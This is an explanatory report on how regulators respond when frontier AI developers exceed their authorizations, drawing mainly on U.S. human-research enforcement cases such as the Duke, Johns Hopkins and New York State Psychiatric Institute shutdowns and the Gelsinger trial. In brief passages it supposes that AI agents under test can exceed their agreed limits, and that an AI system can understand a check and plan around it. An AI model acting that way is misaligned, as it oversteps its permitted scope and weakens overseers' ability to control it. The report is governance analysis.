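# How oversight bodies respond when frontier AI developers exceed what they were authorized to do

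## What it means to exceed an authorization, and what overseers can do about it

An oversight body is an organization with formal power to approve, inspect, restrict or punish an activity. A committee that approves a drug trial, for example, approves only that trial, with a stated number of patients, stated doses and a duty to report injuries. The activity, its limits and its conditions make up the authorized scope, and anyone who goes outside that scope has exceeded the authorization, even if nobody gets hurt. Hospitals and universities have worked under rules like these for decades, while frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are only beginning to do so.

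Regulators tend to learn that a developer exceeded its authorization only after the company has finished training the model, and by then it may have been selling access for months. The regulator must then work out what it can still do, and which of its options would make the company less likely to do the same thing again. There have been only a few such cases in AI so far. There have been far more in research on human subjects, many with public findings, so most of the usable evidence comes from that field.

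### Four kinds of authorization

What a regulator can do after a breach depends heavily on what sort of permission the developer had.

A licence is a permission that a company must hold before it starts. Acting without one is unlawful whatever the outcome, and the body that issued it can usually revoke it. Most frontier developers need no licence to train a model. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly withholds authority for one: nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. The order provides for a voluntary scheme instead, in which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted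 partners get it. (A separate US order that month took two Anthropic models offline.)

Some bills would require developers to get licences. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes one that would make laboratories get a permit for work on "advanced" AI, with 20-year prison sentences for the worst offenders and ten-year industry bans for individual employees. Another, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it with two other frontier AI bills in early December; Congress has passed none of the three. They add that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, so whether developers need permission is less clear for releasing a model than for training one.

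The second kind of authorization is a condition attached to money or to some other approval. A university that accepts a federal grant also accepts its rules, and can lose the grant if it breaks them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a 2026 paper on veto powers over AI, suggests that this feature of research oversight could carry over to AI, with funding made conditional on review. Such conditions have less force when the recipient has less need for the money.

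Developers also write their own safety frameworks, which set out what tests they will run and what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. On its own, a framework is only a promise, but a statute can give it legal force by requiring the company to publish and follow it. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. This report covers California's law and the EU AI Act later. Under this arrangement, the company writes much of its own authorized scope, and a vague framework is hard to exceed.

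Public pledges without a statute behind them do not count as authorizations. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have told the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). No regulator will be able to punish a company just for missing that date.

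The last kind is the agreed limits of a test: which systems the testers may touch, which people they may involve, and for how long. These limits may sit in a contract, a research protocol or a website's rules. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes controls on the pace of frontier AI, argues that contracts are weak here because they bind only those who sign, and a laboratory facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work outside the contract's reach. Tests of AI agents are a further complication because an agent can exceed the limits without any employee having decided to do so.

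When a frontier developer breaches its authorization, it will usually have broken a condition, departed from its own framework or let a test run past its limits. It will seldom have trained a model without a licence.

### How the United States authorizes research on people

American research on people runs mainly on conditions, with permission at two levels: the individual study and the institution that hosts it.

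The study needs permission from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. The IRB reviews the protocol, the written plan of the study, and can approve it, reject it or ask for changes. If the researchers later want to change the plan, they must get the IRB's approval first, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard to participants. The IRB may also suspend or end its approval of a running study if researchers depart from the IRB's requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm, according to *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. It must then promptly report its decision and reasons to the investigator, the institution and the head of the federal department concerned.

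A university or hospital that wants money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for research on people must first have an assurance, a written promise to follow the federal rules. One of the department's own offices, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), approves and enforces these assurances. Until 2000 the office was called OPRR and was part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research. HHS moved it out to reduce the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *OHRP Generally Conducted Its Compliance Activities Independently* (2017). OHRP has authority only over HHS-funded research, except at institutions that choose to extend their assurance to all their research.

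The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees trials of drugs, devices and other products that a company wants to bring to market, and has its own rules for protecting participants. When HHS also funds a trial, the two offices share oversight. IRBs have the same power to suspend research under the FDA's rules and must promptly report any suspension. The FDA can also disqualify an investigator, which bars that person from receiving experimental products for trials.

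A catalogue of past findings by HHS gives a fair idea of what exceeding an approval looks like in practice. Researchers ran studies that no IRB had approved. They changed protocols before asking for approval, or without ever asking. Institutions failed to report unexpected problems and serious violations. IRBs let research continue after its approval expired. In one type of case, an official of the institution delayed or reversed a suspension that an IRB had voted for. Some of this looks like disobedience and some like poor paperwork, and the difference matters when choosing a remedy.

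### What OHRP can do after a breach

Under OHRP's current procedures, which date from January 2024, a case usually begins with a complaint. Anyone can file one, including a participant, a family member or a study coordinator, and they can do so anonymously. If OHRP has jurisdiction and thinks the matter deserves an investigation, it writes to the institution, describing the allegation and asking the institution to investigate itself. The institution replies in writing by a set date and includes its records. If it finds a violation, it also proposes a corrective action plan, which lists the changes it will make to prevent a recurrence. OHRP can follow up with more questions, interviews, outside experts or a site visit. In rare cases, where participants may be in danger, it can require an immediate suspension at the outset.

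At the end OHRP issues a determination letter, its published statement of whether the institution broke the rules. If it did, the procedures give five possible outcomes:

1. OHRP requires the institution to carry out corrective actions.
2. OHRP restricts the institution's assurance or attaches conditions to it. This can go as far as suspending all HHS-supported research on people there until the institution meets OHRP's terms, although participants already in a study may continue if that is in their best interests.
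3. OHRP recommends that HHS suspend an institution or investigator from particular projects, or remove them permanently.
4. OHRP recommends debarment, a ban on receiving federal money that applies across the whole government.
5. OHRP refers the matter to another federal agency that funds or oversees the research.

The first four measures run roughly from mildest to harshest. Referral passes the case on, and may lead to something severe or to nothing. OHRP can impose only corrective action and limits on the assurance by itself; removal and debarment need the agreement of somebody else in government. OHRP can make an institution stop or change what it is doing, or lose money it hoped to receive, but it cannot impose a fine.

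In the AI literature, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) distinguishes enforcement that punishes past violations from measures aimed at future ones. OHRP strongly favors the latter. Once it considers the corrective action plan adequate, it closes the investigation, and the institution may face no further penalty for what it did.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) can also settle a case without a public finding. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes a complaint about a surgeon who performed experimental orthopedic operations without IRB approval. The institution confirmed the complaint, sent the surgeon for more training and made the surgeon withdraw a publication. OHRP accepted this response without opening a formal evaluation or issuing a determination letter, so the public record of findings does not include a case that most people would consider serious.

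Asking an accused institution to investigate itself is somewhat lax, because the institution has a strong incentive to keep its answer narrow. But it also holds the records and knows the study. In 2017 the Office for Human Research Protections had four compliance staff for more than 13,000 institutions, so it could hardly have investigated alone. A regulator of AI would start from a similar position, because the developer holds the training logs and employs most of the people who can read them.

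### Deterrence and the expected penalty

A sanction can change how the sanctioned party behaves later (specific deterrence) and how others who see what happened behave (general deterrence).

Sanctioning a party may not make it less likely to offend again, an effect known as specific deterrence. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on crime, reports that people sent to prison appear to reoffend as much as, or slightly more than, people given other sanctions. This finding may not transfer to universities and AI companies, but it is a reason to check what each sanctioned party did next before concluding that the sanction worked.

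For general deterrence the standard starting point is an economic one. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as a gamble in which the offender gets the gain either way and pays the penalty only if caught. For someone who cares only about the average result, a breach pays when

G > p × S

where G is the gain, p is the chance of being caught and sanctioned, and S is the cost of the sanction. The product p × S is the expected penalty.

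A smaller fine can deter breaches better than a larger one if the regulator is more likely to catch them. In a hypothetical case, a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a required review and starting a training run three months early. If the regulator threatens a fine of $1 billion but catches only one such breach in fifty, the expected penalty is $20 million, and the developer gains $30 million on average by skipping the review. If a different regulator can fine only $60 million but catches nineteen breaches in twenty, the expected penalty is $57 million, and the developer loses $7 million on average.

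The regulator with the billion-dollar fine could raise the expected penalty to $60 million by tripling either the fine or its rate of detection. Tripling the fine looks cheaper because it requires no extra inspectors. For offenders who are indifferent to risk, Becker likewise concluded that a regulator should catch almost none of them and punish those few very severely.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work on a company. In Becker's model, an offender who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment itself. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so past some point a larger maximum fine adds nothing. Nagin concludes from the evidence on crime that the certainty of being caught deters, while extra severity on top of an already heavy penalty does little. The threat of a short but near-certain spell in jail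 got people to pay overdue court fines, while much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Getting caught may deter partly because offenders lose standing and face the censure of others, apart from any formal penalty. If the same is true of institutions, a published determination letter could deter a little even with no penalty attached.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same rule to an Indian data-protection law. In its illustration, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while not complying carries a 15 percent chance of a 2.5 billion rupee fine and a further 1 billion in lost reputation. The expected cost of not complying is 525 million rupees, so the company complies, as it would at any probability above about 3 percent. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more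 than the size of the fine. That seems right for those numbers, but they assume the company gains little by breaking the rule. If the gain were ten times larger, as the value of a lead in frontier AI might be, the break-even probability would rise to about 29 percent, and the same company would take the risk at 15 percent.

OHRP's record hints at how low the probability of consequences can be. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that OHRP received an average of 123 allegations a year between 2000 and 2015, and that in the last five of those years it completed about five evaluations a year in response to allegations. The true chance of consequences was higher than that ratio, because many allegations lay outside OHRP's jurisdiction and it handled others informally. But the ratio also leaves out breaches that never led to an allegation, which nobody can count.

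The rule also assumes that somebody weighed the gain against the risk. Missed annual reviews and IRB meetings without a quorum probably result more from disorganization than from calculation. In such cases, a corrective action plan may achieve more than a fine.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Research oversight is an imperfect model for overseeing AI, most obviously because universities and AI developers are funded differently. Universities depend on federal grants, so a restricted assurance or a debarment can stop much of their work. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers. If debarred, they would lose their government contracts, which may hurt, but they could continue training models. The FDA is a closer model in this respect because it regulates products, including those of companies that have never taken a grant.

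*Who Can Say No?* raises the broader objection that older oversight systems developed around activities that moved more slowly, stayed within one country and could mostly be undone. An AI system may also be able to understand a check and plan around it, which a drug cannot do. The objection applies most to approval and monitoring in advance, and less to studying what institutions do after an overseer has caught them, where the incentives look more alike.

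The harder difference is that a trained model persists after the activity stops. When OHRP suspends a study, researchers stop enrolling people and, in most cases, stop exposing them to the procedure. When a regulator halts a training run that has already produced a working model, the company can still copy the model, sell access to it or use it to build the next one. Research on people has a similar gap, because IRBs review how researchers conduct a study but have no say over what others do with the published results. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* treats this limit as a weakness of IRBs as a template for AI oversight. The gap is tolerable in medicine because the main danger is to the participants. With a frontier model, much of the danger comes from later use, so an order that ends the unauthorized activity lets the company keep what it gained unless the regulator can also restrict the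 model or have it destroyed.

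## Stopping all research at an institution: Duke, Johns Hopkins and the New York State Psychiatric Institute

Suspending an institution's assurance is OHRP's harshest measure, and it halts even studies that nobody has complained about. Duke University Medical Center lost its assurance in 1999 and Johns Hopkins lost its own in 2001. Both got them back within days, but the New York State Psychiatric Institute waited more than 18 months.

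### Duke University Medical Center, 1999

In December 1998 five staff of OPRR, as OHRP was then called, and four outside consultants spent two days at Duke reviewing more than 50 protocols and the minutes of eight IRB meetings. Officials said at the time that they had picked Duke at random, according to The Cancer Letter's *NIH Orders Duke Medical Center To Stop Enrollment In Human Research Studies* (1999), which drew on OPRR's own letters. But twenty years later Michael Carome, who had run OPRR's compliance work, said in Medscape Medical News' *Grants to Duke Suspended Amid Concern for Patient Safety* that a number of allegations had led to the visit.

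OPRR sent Duke a list of 22 deficiencies or concerns. A single IRB was overseeing about 2,000 studies. It had met without a quorum, kept inconsistent records and done little to monitor studies after they began. The director and assistant director of Duke's grants office, whose work depended on research funding, were voting members of the board.

At this point OPRR restricted Duke's assurance but did not stop all research. It asked for a corrective action plan and recommended a second IRB. It also told Duke to stop enrolling people in any study where the IRB's file lacked the grant application or the application did not match the protocol. Duke halted enrollment in 11 projects.

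Over the next four months Duke sent three reports, and OPRR found each inadequate. In the first, dated 1 February, Duke wrote that it had removed the two grants officials from the IRB. OPRR found that they had voted at three meetings in January and February, the last on the same day as the report. Without them the board had no quorum, so its decisions at those meetings were invalid. Duke had also not hired a full-time administrator for the IRB, and it did not expect to recruit and train members for a second board until July or August.

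On Monday 10 May 1999, OPRR suspended the assurance, citing "a failure of leadership". About 2,000 studies had to stop enrolling participants. A 12-member task force wrote a new plan and took it to OPRR in Maryland that Thursday, and OPRR lifted the suspension the next day. Carome called the plan "very good" in the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999). Duke had to set up the second IRB by 1 June, train IRB members better, re-review the projects the board had approved at the invalid meetings, and report to OPRR every quarter.

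Duke objected only mildly. Duke Health's announcement during the halt, *Duke Medical Center Acts to Strengthen Procedures for Human Subject Studies*, stressed that nobody had received improper care. Ralph Snyderman, who headed the medical center, conceded afterwards that "we should have done it faster". Physicians were more upset. One told the Duke Chronicle that he had sent a patient with chest pains home on the first day of therapy, and a cancer researcher told The Cancer Letter that some of the patients he was turning away had no alternative outside the trials.

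Duke still had no working second board after nearly five months of correspondence, but four days into the halt on new participants, it agreed to have one in less than three weeks. The deficiencies were the same in December and in May, so the halt seems to have made Duke act faster.

### The other shutdowns, and what they did to everyone else

OPRR began investigating more institutions on site after June 1998, when the HHS Office of Inspector General warned that IRBs could no longer do all that was expected of them. It had investigated only one in the preceding 14 months. It investigated ten in the next 22, and by March 2000 it had made seven institutions suspend some or all of their federally funded research, according to the Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000). The institutions where OPRR halted research in this period included Duke, Rush-Presbyterian-St. Luke's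 in Chicago and the Veterans Affairs hospital in West Los Angeles. Black, in *Research and Human Subjects*, adds Virginia Commonwealth University and the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and Johnson adds the University of Illinois at Chicago.

The Inspector General credited these suspensions with a "sentinel effect", meaning that other institutions took notice. Newspapers and medical journals covered them prominently. Attendance at the main conference on research ethics rose from about 900 to 1,300 in a year, and its first session included a talk on the ten most common compliance problems. This is decent evidence that people were worried, but weaker evidence that they changed how they reviewed research. The Inspector General admitted she could not tell how fully institutions had responded.

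Johns Hopkins was a close peer of Duke and had every reason to notice what had happened there. In October 2000, OHRP had also written to Hopkins that IRBs must review ongoing studies in a "substantive and meaningful" way. Nine months later, OHRP found much the same faults at Hopkins as OPRR had found at Duke, so the example of Duke had not deterred Hopkins enough to prevent them.

### Johns Hopkins, 2001

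In May 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at the Johns Hopkins Asthma and Allergy Center, inhaled hexamethonium in a study of how healthy lungs respond to irritants. She developed a cough, entered intensive care five days after the dose and died on 2 June (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2002). Hopkins's internal investigation concluded that the experiment had most likely killed her.

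The researchers had departed from the protocol their IRB approved. They changed the drug's solvent twice, skipped a required contamination test, and replaced the device that delivered the aerosol. The first participant had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. In its suspension letter of 19 July 2001, OHRP found that the researchers had not reported this promptly, and had given the drug to more people before the first participant recovered.

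The approval itself was also defective. The researchers and the IRB had both missed published literature linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which a routine database search would have found. The IRB did not know that the supplier had labeled the chemical for laboratory use only, and it had never reviewed the study at a convened meeting, although the rules required it to. Even if the researchers had followed their protocol exactly, they would have given people a drug whose safety nobody had properly checked.

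The FDA separately faulted the researchers for giving people an experimental drug without first applying to the agency for permission. According to *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001), both the investigator and the IRB had thought an application unnecessary because the study examined how lungs work and did not test the drug as a treatment.

OHRP visited from 16 to 18 July and found that the asthma study was typical. At most IRB meetings, members approved new protocols without anyone presenting or discussing them individually. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. On 19 July OHRP suspended the assurance, which covered the medical school and six other institutions. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reported that the suspension affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants.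 PBS's *Research Halt* reported that Hopkins would temporarily lose $300 million in federal funding.

Hopkins called the suspension "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous". In an Associated Press story, News On 6's *Johns Hopkins' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* (2001), a spokeswoman said that OHRP had shown "utter disregard of patients' health", and the dean of the medical school called the measures draconian. Hopkins had already stopped the work of the researcher responsible and considered that enough.

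Hopkins also disputed some of the findings. It argued that a subcommittee screened each protocol before the full board met, so members already knew the relevant issues. OHRP replied that the screening had replaced the board's review in most cases. Hopkins also pointed out that the rules set no deadline for writing minutes. OHRP agreed, but did not think this excused going nine months without them.

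Hopkins nevertheless sent a corrective action plan on 21 July, and OHRP reinstated the assurance the next day. OHRP's letter of 22 July 2001 set out a staged return:

- Low-risk studies that qualified for a simpler review could resume at once if an IRB had properly approved them.
- Riskier studies could resume if a full board had approved them at a meeting in the past year, with minutes showing that members had discussed and voted on each one.
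- Everything else had to wait until a full board had reviewed it.

Hopkins got its assurance back after three days, but the boards had discussed few protocols individually, so many of the riskier studies must have waited longer. The common description of this as a three-day halt is therefore misleading. Hopkins also had to add a fourth IRB, train its reviewers and researchers, and send OHRP monthly progress reports.

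Hopkins had to review its studies again before they could resume. It started immediately, but minutes from late July 2001 show that some of the new reviews were poor. In one meeting, a researcher told the board that it did not have the whole protocol, and the board approved the study anyway. A member who thought a consent form was inaccurate said it was "not worth holding up the study to fix it". Another board approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist present, though its chair said he wished they had one. OHRP raised all of these problems in its letter of 3 October 2001, but it also praised the "extraordinary effort" of Hopkins staff and the quality of the reviews at Bayview, the Hopkins hospital whose board had approved the asthma study.

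A regulator that makes an AI developer redo skipped safety tests before resuming a training run should expect the developer to rush them. OHRP caught similar haste only because it had asked for the minutes.

### The New York State Psychiatric Institute, 2021 to 2025

The New York State Psychiatric Institute is a state research hospital that shares buildings and staff with Columbia University. Bret Rutherford, a psychiatrist there, ran a trial of levodopa, a Parkinson's drug, in older adults with depression and slowed thinking or walking. The protocol approved by the IRB excluded anyone taking medication for depression.

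The researchers struggled to recruit people who met the criteria. They enrolled some who were taking antidepressants and then tapered them off the drugs. The protocol did not mention this step, and the consent form did not warn of its risks. One participant who was tapered off antidepressants was then assigned to the placebo group and died by suicide in 2021.

The institute reported the death to OHRP that August but left out the tapering, which ten participants had undergone. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the part of NIH that funded the trial, noticed the omission. Rutherford told NIMH that tapering was standard practice at his clinic, that his grant application had discussed it, and that its absence from the protocol was inadvertent. OHRP's *Determination Letter* (2023) describes what the two agencies then found. Auditors checked the files of 45 participants and could not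 confirm that 41 of them had been eligible. In a related study, the IRB had asked Rutherford to add the tapering to both the protocol and the consent form. He added it only to the protocol, and the IRB approved the consent form several times without it.

By the end of 2021, NIMH and the IRB had stopped Rutherford's studies. The institute then wrote a policy on taking participants off medication, created a compliance office with three full-time staff, and hired an outside auditor at NIH's insistence. The audits kept turning up violations. By June 2023, the institute had reported problems involving four investigators, who had enrolled people without confirming they were eligible or left out safeguards the IRB required.

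The New York State Psychiatric Institute paused all its research on people on 12 June 2023. On 23 June, OHRP restricted its assurance, halting all HHS-supported studies on people there. Altogether the institute stopped 417 studies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital*. The institute reacted differently from Hopkins. In its draft safety plan it admitted "significant deficiencies", and in its statement to Inside Higher Ed it emphasized that it had paused voluntarily.

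OHRP lifted the restriction on 10 January 2025, in a letter that HHS published. By then the institute had agreed to hand its reviews to an outside IRB until its own board had retrained and an external body had vouched for it. It had also agreed to much closer monitoring, starting with a staff visit to each study before it enrolled anyone. Outside monitors would join further visits after the first and third participants enrolled, and six months after the first enrollment. If the external body had concerns after any of these later visits, the researcher would have to stop enrolling immediately.

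Other agencies dealt with the people responsible. In March 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to Rutherford and to the IRB, the second published as *New York State Psychiatric Institute IRB* (2024). The IRB had failed to report the suicide and Rutherford's continuing violations, according to The Transmitter's *FDA describes objectionable conditions at New York State Psychiatric Institute*. In October 2024 HHS announced its finding of misconduct against Rutherford in *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2024). The Transmitter reported at the time that he had recklessly and falsely reported that all participants met the criteria for his studies. He agreed to a three-year ban on federal funding and then a period of supervised research, according to the University of Virginia. Journals retracted or corrected four of his papers, and the trial's public registry entry now labels its data unreliable,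 according to The Transmitter's *Shake-up at top psychiatric institute following suicide in clinical trial*.

### What the institutions did next

By 2003, Duke had set up four new IRBs and raised its annual budget for reviewing research from $200,000 to over $1.5 million, according to Ross McKinney, the medical school's vice-dean for research (Duke Chronicle, 2003). The old budget came to about $100 for each of the 2,000 studies, which could not have paid for much review. McKinney thought OHRP had "probably" been right, because the medical center had not been "giving adequate attention to any one study".

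These are changes in effort, and nobody seems to have measured whether participants at Duke or Hopkins became safer. The next best evidence is whether the same institutions broke the rules again. Neither of the Hopkins cases in OHRP's 2002 letters was a repeat offence. In one, OHRP (2002) investigated a Hopkins scientist's tests of cancer drugs in India, which took place before the July 2001 halt and under a separate assurance. In the other, it found old faults in consent forms and accepted that Hopkins had since made the necessary changes. A lack of later findings would prove little, since OHRP went on to issue far fewer findings, and none in 2021.

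Duke has a worse later record. Akst reported in *NIH Suspended Duke University Grants Amid Misconduct Allegations* that in 2018 NIH suspended seven grants in Duke's psychiatry department over the safety of participants, and reinstated them after an investigation. Carome, by then at the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Medscape Medical News that the problems were "really reminiscent" of those he had seen in 1998 and 1999. This is the closest thing to a repeat in the three cases, but it came 19 years after the first halt and in a single department, and many of the people frightened by that halt had presumably left. It suggests that specific deterrence wears off, but it is weak evidence that the first halt never deterred anyone.

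In March 2019 Duke also paid $112.5 million to settle a whistleblower's lawsuit over misconduct in lung research. The suit relied on the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of false statements. This was a different kind of breach, since an IRB weighs risks to participants and checks consent forms but does not examine whether a laboratory's data are genuine. A better IRB would probably not have caught the fraud. The settlement is therefore little evidence of whether the 1999 halt made Duke more careful with participants, but it does count against the idea that a severe sanction for one kind of violation makes an institution more honest in general.

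It is too early to judge the outcome at the New York State Psychiatric Institute, because OHRP closed the case in April 2025 on the understanding that the institute would send monthly reports until at least December 2026. In the closing letter, which HHS published, OHRP promised a follow-up visit only "resources permitting". The former director of OHRP's compliance division said in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society that the case had already taken 60 to 70 percent of the division's time. At that rate, OHRP could not have handled a second case of the same size at the same time.

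### Paperwork, patients and milder remedies

Some critics think the shutdowns slowed research on people without making it safer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose an outside IRB, argues that federal inspectors concentrated on small procedural faults. It says universities feared for their grants and hired compliance staff, and their IRBs then focused more on documentation than on ethical judgment. IFP takes much of this argument from *Regulating Human Research*, a book by the sociologist Sarah Babb.

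This is partly true. Most of what OPRR found at Duke concerned records, quorums and membership. At Hopkins, boards were approving protocols they had not fully seen, but OHRP also objected that they recorded some votes only as "unanimous". Duke's leaders argued in *Science* in January 2000 that the government should streamline its rules, according to Duke Health. The Inspector General, who welcomed the suspensions, also thought that IRBs spent too much time on reviews of "questionable protective value", but she blamed the rules, which were older than the shutdowns. The threat of a halt pushes institutions to do everything the rules require, including the parts that protect nobody.

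It is not always obvious in advance which parts those are. One requirement the Inspector General questioned was that IRBs review complete grant applications before the government decides on funding. OPRR had made Duke stop enrolling participants in studies whose applications and protocols did not match, which must have looked like a clerical matter. But Rutherford's grant application discussed the tapering, which his approved protocol left out. Anyone at the institute who had compared the two documents would have found the problem before the first participant enrolled.

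A better criticism is that the early remedies acted at the wrong stage. More boards, fuller minutes and training improve the decision to approve a study, but they do little to reveal whether researchers then keep to what the board approved. The Inspector General complained in 2000 that IRBs knew little of what happened once a study began, and two decades later Rutherford's team was able to go on tapering participants' medication for the same reason. The visits that the psychiatric institute agreed to in 2025 address this problem directly, so they are a more useful model than Duke's extra boards for dealing with AI developers that might exceed an authorization.

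The other complaint is that a halt harms patients in unrelated trials. OPRR and OHRP both let existing participants continue where stopping would hurt them, so the halts mainly affected people about to enroll. Physicians at Duke turned such people away. It is hard to say how much they lost, because an experimental treatment may turn out to be useless or harmful, and nobody seems to have counted the injuries caused by any of the three halts. IFP cites an estimate that delays to a heart-attack trial called ISIS-2 caused several thousand deaths, but the shutdowns did not cause those delays, since the trial published its results in 1988, a decade earlier. In Relias Media's *Public says no such thing as too much regulation*, some critics of the Hopkins halt argued that suspending a leading hospital may only send participants to places with weaker protections.

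Defenders of the halts reply that nothing milder had worked. This is convincing at Duke, where OPRR had tried a list of deficiencies, a partial halt and repeated warnings. Carome said that by May "we felt that we had no choice". The New York institute had also written new policies and hired new staff, and its audits still found violations. But an institution that audits more will find more violations, so the rising number of reports does not prove that conduct was getting worse.

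This reply is weaker for Hopkins. Hopkins had answered OHRP's October 2000 letter that December, and nearly seven months later OHRP had still not written back. OHRP later acknowledged that the December report had appeared to show deficiencies in the review of ongoing studies, but said it could not judge how serious they were without a visit. A visit in January would probably have found the same unexamined protocols, months before Roche inhaled the drug. OHRP halted research at Hopkins before exhausting milder measures, which it had started and then failed to follow up. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Human Research Oversight Expands* (2001), one purpose of the halt was to show that OHRP would not tolerate lax oversight even at the most eminent institutions.

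A Duke professor told the Duke Chronicle that he would have preferred OPRR to give Duke an ultimatum first, a step between another letter and an immediate halt. An ultimatum with a deadline might have produced the same four days of frantic work while the trials kept running. But it would have worked only if Duke had believed it, and by early 1999 OPRR had halted research at so few institutions that Duke might well have ignored the threat.

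## Sanctions on individual scientists: James Wilson and He Jiankui

A regulator can sanction the scientist who ran a study instead of halting all research at the institution, which makes hundreds of scientists stop work because of what a few colleagues did. James Wilson led an American gene-therapy trial in which an 18-year-old died, and he eventually accepted limits on his clinical research without admitting wrongdoing. In China, He Jiankui went to prison after making the first gene-edited babies.

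### How the Pennsylvania trial left its protocol

Jesse Gelsinger had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), an enzyme that the liver needs to turn toxic ammonia into urea. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, which Wilson directed. The researchers put a working OTC gene into a modified adenovirus, a relative of the viruses that cause colds, and infused it into the liver. To learn what dose people could tolerate, they treated six small groups in turn and raised the dose each time. Gelsinger was in the last group and died on 17 September, four days after his infusion.

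Participants in a trial like this depend heavily on its stopping rules. Wilson's protocol required the study to stop if a single participant had a severe (Grade III) reaction. The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), which sets out the agency's charges against Wilson, lists two participants with Grade III rises in liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage. Wilson did not stop the study after either reaction.

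The researchers also enrolled people whom the protocol excluded. One participant's level of antibodies against the virus was exactly 1,280, and the protocol required less than 1,280. The difference was small, but it matters because the FDA had refused to drop this limit about two weeks before the infusion. Another participant had ammonia readings of 114 and 91 in the last three days before treatment, when the limit was 70. The FDA blacked out the names, but this man appears to be Gelsinger. The ammonia limit had originally been 50. When the researchers raised it, they sent their IRB a summary that listed dozens of changes to the protocol but omitted this one.

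According to the FDA, Wilson's progress reports to the IRB were misleading. In August 1997 he reported that no participants had had adverse effects, although all three people treated so far had had mild or moderate reactions. A year later he reported no significant toxicity, seven weeks after a Grade III reaction. On 9 August 1999, less than six weeks before Gelsinger died, Wilson wrote that "all participants have remained well", although six of them had had Grade III reactions since the previous report.

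The consent form also omitted risks and side effects. In October 1998 a monkey that received the same virus developed a dangerous clotting disorder within two days. Two more monkeys developed the disorder after receiving related viruses, and researchers put them down. Wilson's team treated another person that November and one more about four months later without adding the risk to the form. The form also did not mention the chills, nausea and vomiting that most participants had.

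Wilson conceded that the form should have covered these things, but he defended himself on most other points. He said that he was the trial's sponsor and had delegated much of the recruitment and care of participants, and that he had corrected his figures in later annual reports. The FDA replied that he had signed a form accepting responsibility for the whole study, and that a correction one year late did not help an IRB that had already had to decide whether higher doses were safe.

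But the FDA knew of at least one severe reaction while the trial was running and let the trial continue. After a Grade III reaction in the fourth group, it required Wilson to add a participant to that group, and it later complained that he had not told the IRBs about the change. This does not excuse what Wilson told the IRB, but it makes it harder to blame the death on him alone.

### Five years from the death to the settlement

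The FDA suspended all eight of the institute's gene-therapy trials on 21 January 2000 (Halim, *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*). In March it sent Wilson a 20-page warning letter and refused to lift the suspension, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000). By early summer the university had decided that the institute would stop human trials and work only with molecules, cells and animals (The Pennsylvania Gazette, *IHGT Gets Another Warning from FDA*). Gelsinger's family sued that September and soon settled with the university.

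Wilson had therefore already lost his clinical research when the FDA opened a case against him personally on 30 November 2000. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Wilson may lose research ability* (2000) reported that some people called disqualification "the death penalty" for scientists. Wilson answered the charges in March 2001. The FDA rejected his answers in February 2002 and offered him a hearing. The case did not end until February 2005, when the Justice Department settled it together with a civil fraud claim.

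The government had used the False Claims Act, on the theory that the researchers and their institutions had obtained federal grants with false statements. The University of Pennsylvania paid $517,496. Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of Wilson's collaborators worked, paid $514,622. The terms for Wilson appear in the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005):

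- He could not sponsor any FDA-regulated trial for five years.
- He had to complete training in the protection of participants, and then work for three years under an approved monitor or an outside research company, on one study at a time.
- A special monitor would watch his animal research wherever it might affect people's safety, and report to the NIH and the FDA twice a year.
- He had to lecture and write an article on the lessons of the trial, and to argue for including a statement from the Gelsinger family if they wanted to make one.

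The restrictions on Wilson ran for five years, until 9 February 2010, and would last longer if he had not finished the training and supervised work by then. His two main collaborators, Mark Batshaw and Steven Raper, accepted three years of training and monitoring. The three scientists and the two institutions did not admit the allegations and maintained that their conduct had been "at all times lawful and appropriate".

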